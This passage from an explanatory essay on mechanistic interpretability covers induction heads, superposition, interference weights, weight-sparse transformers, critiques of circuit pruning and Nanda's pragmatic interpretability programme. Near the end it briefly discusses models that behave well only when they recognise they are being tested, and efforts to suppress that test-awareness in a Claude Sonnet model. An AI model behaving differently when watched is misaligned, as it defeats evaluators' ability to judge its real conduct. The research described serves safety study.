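3. The networks that people understand may therefore lack the mechanisms they want to explain.

The first step is true of the work so far. Nanda and colleagues say that even their one-layer network took a great deal of manual effort to analyse. This may change, and researchers have begun to measure how much capability a model loses when they train it to be easier to understand. The argument then moves from a claim about behaviour, in the second step, to a conclusion about mechanisms. But a capable model could plan by combining simpler mechanisms that small networks also have. The argument is therefore a reason to check whether findings from small networks carry over to capable models, but not a reason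 to expect that none will.

Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, raised a different objection in a 2023 series on interpretability. He argues that explaining a network's mechanism amounts to writing a program that does the same thing, a problem computer scientists already study under names such as program synthesis. In his view, interpretability researchers in AI safety failed to recognise this, which led to "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems". A person who recognises trigonometry in a one-layer network has solved the problem by hand, which doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a network with billions of weights. This objection would apply even if small and large networks worked in the same way.

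One reply is that simple cases have often led to general theories. Physicists can solve the equations for the hydrogen atom exactly but not those for helium, yet the orbitals they found in hydrogen help explain the rest of the periodic table. This history is hard to use as evidence, though, because people remember the simple cases that worked and forget the others. The helix result supports the reply more directly. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew what to look for in GPT-J because they had the Clock algorithm from the small network, an advantage that Jonas and Kording also wanted when they studied the microprocessor. But researchers who know what to look for may stop at a partial match.

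### Induction heads and superposition

Two other ideas from small models have had more influence on the study of large ones. The first is the induction head, which also appears in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. If a text contains "Zorvax Pell" and later "Zorvax" again, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Zorvax" and makes the model more likely to predict "Pell" next. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021 in attention-only transformers, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues then found them in models of many sizes.

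This case answers part of Casper's objection. People found the mechanism by hand, but once they knew what it did, a short program could search for it in any model whose weights were available. The case also shows that a toy model can be too small to contain a mechanism. Induction heads depend on a previous token head in an earlier layer, so Elhage and colleagues found them only in networks with at least two layers.

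Induction heads carried over to large models, but how much they explain there is less clear. Olsson and colleagues connected them with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that researchers still disagree about how directly the heads are involved.

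The second idea is superposition. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that it occurs in small networks, which gave researchers a reason to look for features with sparse autoencoders. The method worked first on smaller language models. Anthropic's researchers were not sure it would work on a model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet. They used results from smaller models to plan the large training run, and extracted millions of features from Sonnet's middle layer.

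The toy model of superposition led to a useful tool, the sparse autoencoder. The evidence that the theory holds in large models is weaker, since sparse autoencoders also find apparent features in networks with random weights. Describing a feature as a single direction is also incomplete. The helix represents a number by its position on several circles, and Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The modular-addition network also represents numbers on circles, so in this respect it was a better guide to language models than the toy model of superposition.

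### Which findings should apply to other models

Trott argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model should apply to another. He proposes comparing mechanisms in five ways:

- whether they do the same job
- whether they are in similar places in the network
- whether they develop at similar points in training
- whether they have similar relations to other components
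- whether they have a similar geometry in the weights or activations

Only the first is necessary for two mechanisms to count as the same, but agreement on the others strengthens the claim. Induction heads match on several of them. They do the same job in models of different sizes, tend to be at similar relative depths, develop in similar ways and always work with a head that records the previous token.

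To test the idea, Trott studied heads that attend to the token just before the current one in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and became stronger. Their locations were much less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. A claim about when these heads develop is therefore likely to hold for another Pythia model, but a claim about their layer may not.

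Trott acknowledges that the study covers only one family of models, all trained on the same data. He also identified the heads by what they attend to, without testing what they contribute to the output.

Of the points on Trott's list, the one-layer modular-addition network and GPT-J match best on geometry and on relations between components. They match less well on the task, because ordinary addition is only partly a modular problem. Their match on development is harder to judge. The modular-addition network memorised its training pairs first, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules in Pythia-6.9B built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. But the modular-addition network's circuit also grew gradually, and the delay before such networks generalised disappeared when Nanda and colleagues gave them enough data.

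Trott also suggests that a mechanism is more likely to be widespread if it clearly helps a model predict the next token. Addition modulo 113 rarely does, but addition modulo 10 gives the last digit of every sum. This may be why circles with a period of 10 appear in language models. It doesn't show which algorithm uses the circles, since Zhong and colleagues could change the algorithm by weakening attention while keeping the task the same.

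## Weight-sparse transformers and the cost of being understandable

The modular-addition network is readable largely because it does only one thing. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make language models readable in another way, by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. These models are much easier to understand than ordinary ones, but they need far more computing power to become as capable.

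### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

A model's weights contain its whole program, but they are hard to interpret directly. If two neurons each respond to several unrelated things, the weight between them has no single meaning. Replacing neurons with features solves only part of the problem. Features pass information through the residual stream, and their directions overlap there because it has fewer dimensions than there are features.

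In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart, suppose each feature should raise the score of a different token, and the model reads that score along the feature's direction. Each feature then has a connection of strength 1 to its own token and a useless connection of −0.5 to each of the other two tokens. Researchers call such connections virtual weights and calculate them by multiplying the weight matrices along a path. An interference weight is a virtual weight that does nothing useful or makes the model's predictions worse.

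In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer they had trained at Anthropic on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 numbers per token. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

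One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model processes in pieces. The piece "E" follows "IN", but the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The connection bypasses the MLP, so the transcoder can't be the cause.

The weight does little damage because a large weight can have a small effect. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, the researchers estimate the effect as

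$$\text{effect} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\right],$$

where s is the strength of the source, p is the token's probability and 𝔼 is the average over the training text. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 2 leading to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effect of about 0.00002. A weight of 1 leading to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effect of 0.105, more than 5,000 times as large. The effect of the "utions" weight was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked those weights by effect, capitalised endings came first, with "E" in second place.

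A weight's effect doesn't show whether the weight is useful, so the researchers also removed weights one at a time and measured whether the loss rose or fell. They found helpful and harmful weights of every size. The largest weights were informative for some features, such as one for Chinese text that promotes the tokens that begin Chinese characters. For others, they were misleading. One feature is active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and another path, through attention, almost exactly cancels the variation in that input.

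The most effective virtual weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still leaves about 50 million of the 331 million weights, for a model with only one layer. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would leave fewer weights. The model was also still improving when they stopped training, so a longer run might have removed some of the harmful weights.

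### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) prevent much of this tangle from forming. They train a transformer similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they keep only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually reduce the number of weights they keep over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

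Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. The model has too few connections to spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network, because this made the circuits even smaller.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks to measure how readable a model is, each asking it to choose between two next tokens. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string so that it can continue with ".add" or "+=". For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly 86%.

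The parts of a circuit are single neurons, single numbers inside attention heads, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each part has a switch. If the switch is off, the part keeps its average value over the training text, whatever the input. A training procedure adjusts all the switches together to reduce

$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of parts switched on},$$

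where c sets the price of each part. The researchers then count the connections between the remaining parts.

A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task with every other part frozen at its average. Gao and colleagues test whether the circuit is also necessary by freezing it and leaving everything else running. Performance collapses, even though the circuit is a tiny fraction of the network.

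### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

Python accepts both single and double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One model's circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type.
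2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the type. A positive result promotes `")` and a negative one promotes `')`.

Suppose the prompt has ten tokens, the query is 1, and the detector gives a key of 4 on the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of query times key, so the opening mark receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86% of the attention. If the type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.86 or −0.86.

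This is about as close to a complete explanation as anyone has come for a behaviour in a trained language model. It includes the reason for the attention pattern, which Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku left out. It still simplifies a little. Replacing the query with a constant across all the training text raised the loss by about 18% as much as removing the query did. The circuit also uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components (two neurons, a key and a value) and the rest of the network, so the explanation covers what these components do in this task, but not everything they do.

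A more complicated circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. If the same two brackets are among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and we would expect the model to write only one, which is wrong.

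Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full model, where long nested lists caused errors. They also made the model write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results are more persuasive than the pruning tests because they come from the intact model, on inputs not used in the search. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so those models may count brackets in a similar way.

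The researchers explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day of work each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. In the bracket circuit, they removed redundant parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate, which can hide superposition if done carelessly.

### What readability costs

An ordinary network has more nonzero weights than a sparse one of the same shape, so a fair comparison has to use models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and an ordinary model with the same loss on Python code. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ordinary model's.

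If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. It has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. But the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

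Circuit size is only one measure of readability. A part is also easier to explain if it acts like a switch, so that only on and off matter. When Gao and colleagues limited each value in their circuits to two levels, the circuits generally lost less performance in models with more nonzero weights, so extra sparsity made circuits less readable by this measure.

The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is mainly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits designed for solid blocks, but scattered weights don't fit those circuits, and the rest of the chip can do only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to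 help but think sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing one. They left the existing model unchanged and trained a sparse model alongside it, together with small "bridges" that convert one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate conversion, as well as runs that start in one model, switch to the other through a bridge, and still produce the existing model's original output.

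In one test, researchers gave the ordinary model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single mark and sent the change across a bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit made the ordinary model more likely to end "return True" with a colon, as if the line had said "while True", but the effect was weaker.

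The edits show that the bridges can find useful directions in an ordinary model. They are weaker evidence that the two models work the same way, because the bridges are trained to produce activations that lead to the right output. Like a transcoder, the sparse model could match the original at every bridge but use a different calculation in between.

### Circuits the full model may not use

Even without a bridge, a pruned circuit may work differently from the sparse model it came from. In February 2026, Drori reported a replication that used short children's stories instead of code. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly in two tasks and less consistently in a third. But several findings suggested that pruning can produce circuits that the model doesn't use.

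The most striking test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after the start of a sentence about a boy or a man, and "when" after one about a girl or a woman. There is no reason for a language model to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The real version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten. Finding a small, accurate circuit is therefore not enough to show that the model had the behaviour before pruning.

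This is possible because switching off a part also changes the input to every later part, so a search through thousands of switches can find a combination whose side effects happen to give the right answer. Drori found parts that had one role in the pruned circuit and another in the full model. One part distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In another case, the full model attended strongly to a name, but the pruned circuit attended equally to every word and worked only because its other parts ignored everything except names.

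Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. In sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to Leo. A circuit can get this right by using Leo's gender, or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had different genders, so both rules worked. Of 100 pruning attempts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

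Most of these experiments set unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replace them with averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they required about 100 parts for a simple pronoun task. The results therefore don't directly refute the quotation-mark circuit. They show that the sufficiency test is weak, because pruning searches for circuits that pass it. The necessity test shows that the parts matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes.

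Turner and Wu, who mentored Drori's project, also conclude in their paper on interference weights that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by how small a circuit can be at a given loss. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem, saying that their circuits don't meet the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces values with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse models are easier to understand.

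### Reading one weight at a time

One way to study a sparse model without pruning is to remove a single weight from the intact network and see which predictions change. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of weights from four models. For each weight, they gave a language model the passages where removal had the greatest effect and asked it for a short Python function describing when the weight matters. One such function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

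To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function says it matters. Suppose the loss is 2.3400 normally, 2.3410 without the weight, and 2.3401 after this partial restoration. The function has recovered 0.0009 of the 0.0010 difference, or 90%. They also restore the weight only where the function says it *doesn't* matter, which should recover very little. If it recovers 10%, the score is

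$$\min(0.9,\ 1 - 0.1) = 0.9.$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
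| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The difference between Drori's two models is the best evidence here that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful, because the two have the same architecture and training data. The order of the four models stayed the same when other language models wrote the functions, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

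Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model did not reliably pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation counts the zeros, which make up about 99% of the weights and need no explanation. The pass rates they report may be too low, because a short test on nearby words can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

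Whether a weight can be explained can depend on which functions are allowed to describe it. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. No function of the current token alone could describe this weight, and the best one scored −0.98. When functions could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

These descriptions identify when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Even a complete list of them would explain less than the two steps the model uses to close a quotation mark.

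### Sparse connections from an existing model

Training a sparse model from scratch takes so much compute that it would be useful to get sparse connections from an existing model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. A matrix that adds up four inputs and sends the total to four outputs has 16 connections. Adding a unit in the middle to collect the total and pass it on reduces this to eight, four in and four out.

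In general, the method looks for factors that change the layer's output as little as possible on typical activations h, with at most K nonzero entries:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2.$$

Each unit between A and B reads from a few places and writes to a few, and researchers can remove it like any other component. On one matrix of GPT-2 small, the method achieved a close match with a few thousand tokens of text, while the alternatives, including a transcoder, needed about a million. Its circuits also had fewer connections on four tasks, including the indirect-object task. Some of this advantage comes from how connections are counted, since a single unit with dense factors in that matrix counts as up to 3,840 connections.

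Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90, so they trained the remaining nonzero values further, which lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, reached 3.45. It needed 2.9 billion tokens of training text, compared with 21 million for the factorised version (not counting GPT-2's original training).

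This makes the method look like a substitute for sparse training that takes little compute, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to Gao and colleagues. Only about 68% of the weights in Yan and colleagues' sparse model were zero, and they didn't limit its activations. The further training also aimed to predict text rather than reproduce GPT-2's outputs, so the factorised model may have moved away from the mechanisms it was supposed to reveal.

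Fewer connections don't guarantee meaningful units. Of six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two seemed to concern syntax or names. These descriptions are encouraging, but they are much less detailed than the explanation of the quotation-mark circuit.

### The distance to the most capable models

Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 Alibaba model, but replaced only one of its matrices. The model has 27 billion weights, about a thousand times as many as the nonzero weights in their sparse versions of GPT-2. The companies with the most capable models rarely publish those models' sizes, so an exact size comparison with them isn't possible.

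Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models can do much less than commercial ones. As of late 2026, people use commercial models to write and test whole programs. Most of the sparse models process at most 256 tokens at a time, and the circuits the researchers explained choose between two possible next tokens. The researchers consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model or to explain one fully with their method. They would like to build a readable model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

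### Full understanding or practical tests

Gao and colleagues want to build a series of increasingly capable readable models. They hope that different kinds of transformers learn the same basic mechanisms, so that researchers can look in frontier models for mechanisms they already know from sparse ones. There is some evidence for this, since sparse and ordinary models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two ordinary models trained with different random seeds. But models can predict the same tokens poorly while using different mechanisms, so the shared mistakes on long lists are better evidence.

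Linking a sparse model to a frontier model for only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, would take fewer resources. The announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the whole programme "a very ambitious bet". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail because capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

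Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. By July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models, according to the summary of an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He thought that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would still help if other safety techniques filled the gaps. The team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda presented it in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

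The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, which stands in for the problem and can be measured on today's models. For example, researchers who worry that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test could measure how well they can suppress that recognition. The post recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe, reading the model's chain of thought or adding a direction to its activations, and developing something more complex only if these fail. In Nanda's example, Anthropic worked on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, and adding a direction worked better than more complicated methods.

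Researchers can apply this approach to frontier models now, and it shows when an elaborate method is no better than a simple one. But a good result on a proxy task applies to the real problem only if the two are similar enough. For example, a direction that makes today's models less likely to recognize tests may not work in a later model that represents tests differently. Without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to predict when the method will stop working.

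*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability adds overhead but has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the methods that win will be those that score well rather than those that produce understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. The examples are selective, but requiring early results would probably have excluded some successful research along with the failures.

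The positions are closer in practice than the argument suggests. Nanda's team still recommends exploratory research if it has a time limit and ends with a proxy task. OpenAI's researchers describe studying sparse models as a complement to studying ordinary ones. The two groups still disagree, mostly about how long to wait for understanding to become useful, which depends on how soon people expect dangerous systems.

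Researchers used the bracket circuit to find inputs that fool the full model, and ordinary models too. Both sides could accept a test based on this result. Someone could give one group the circuit and another only the model, allow both the same time and computing power, and count the kinds of mistake each group finds.
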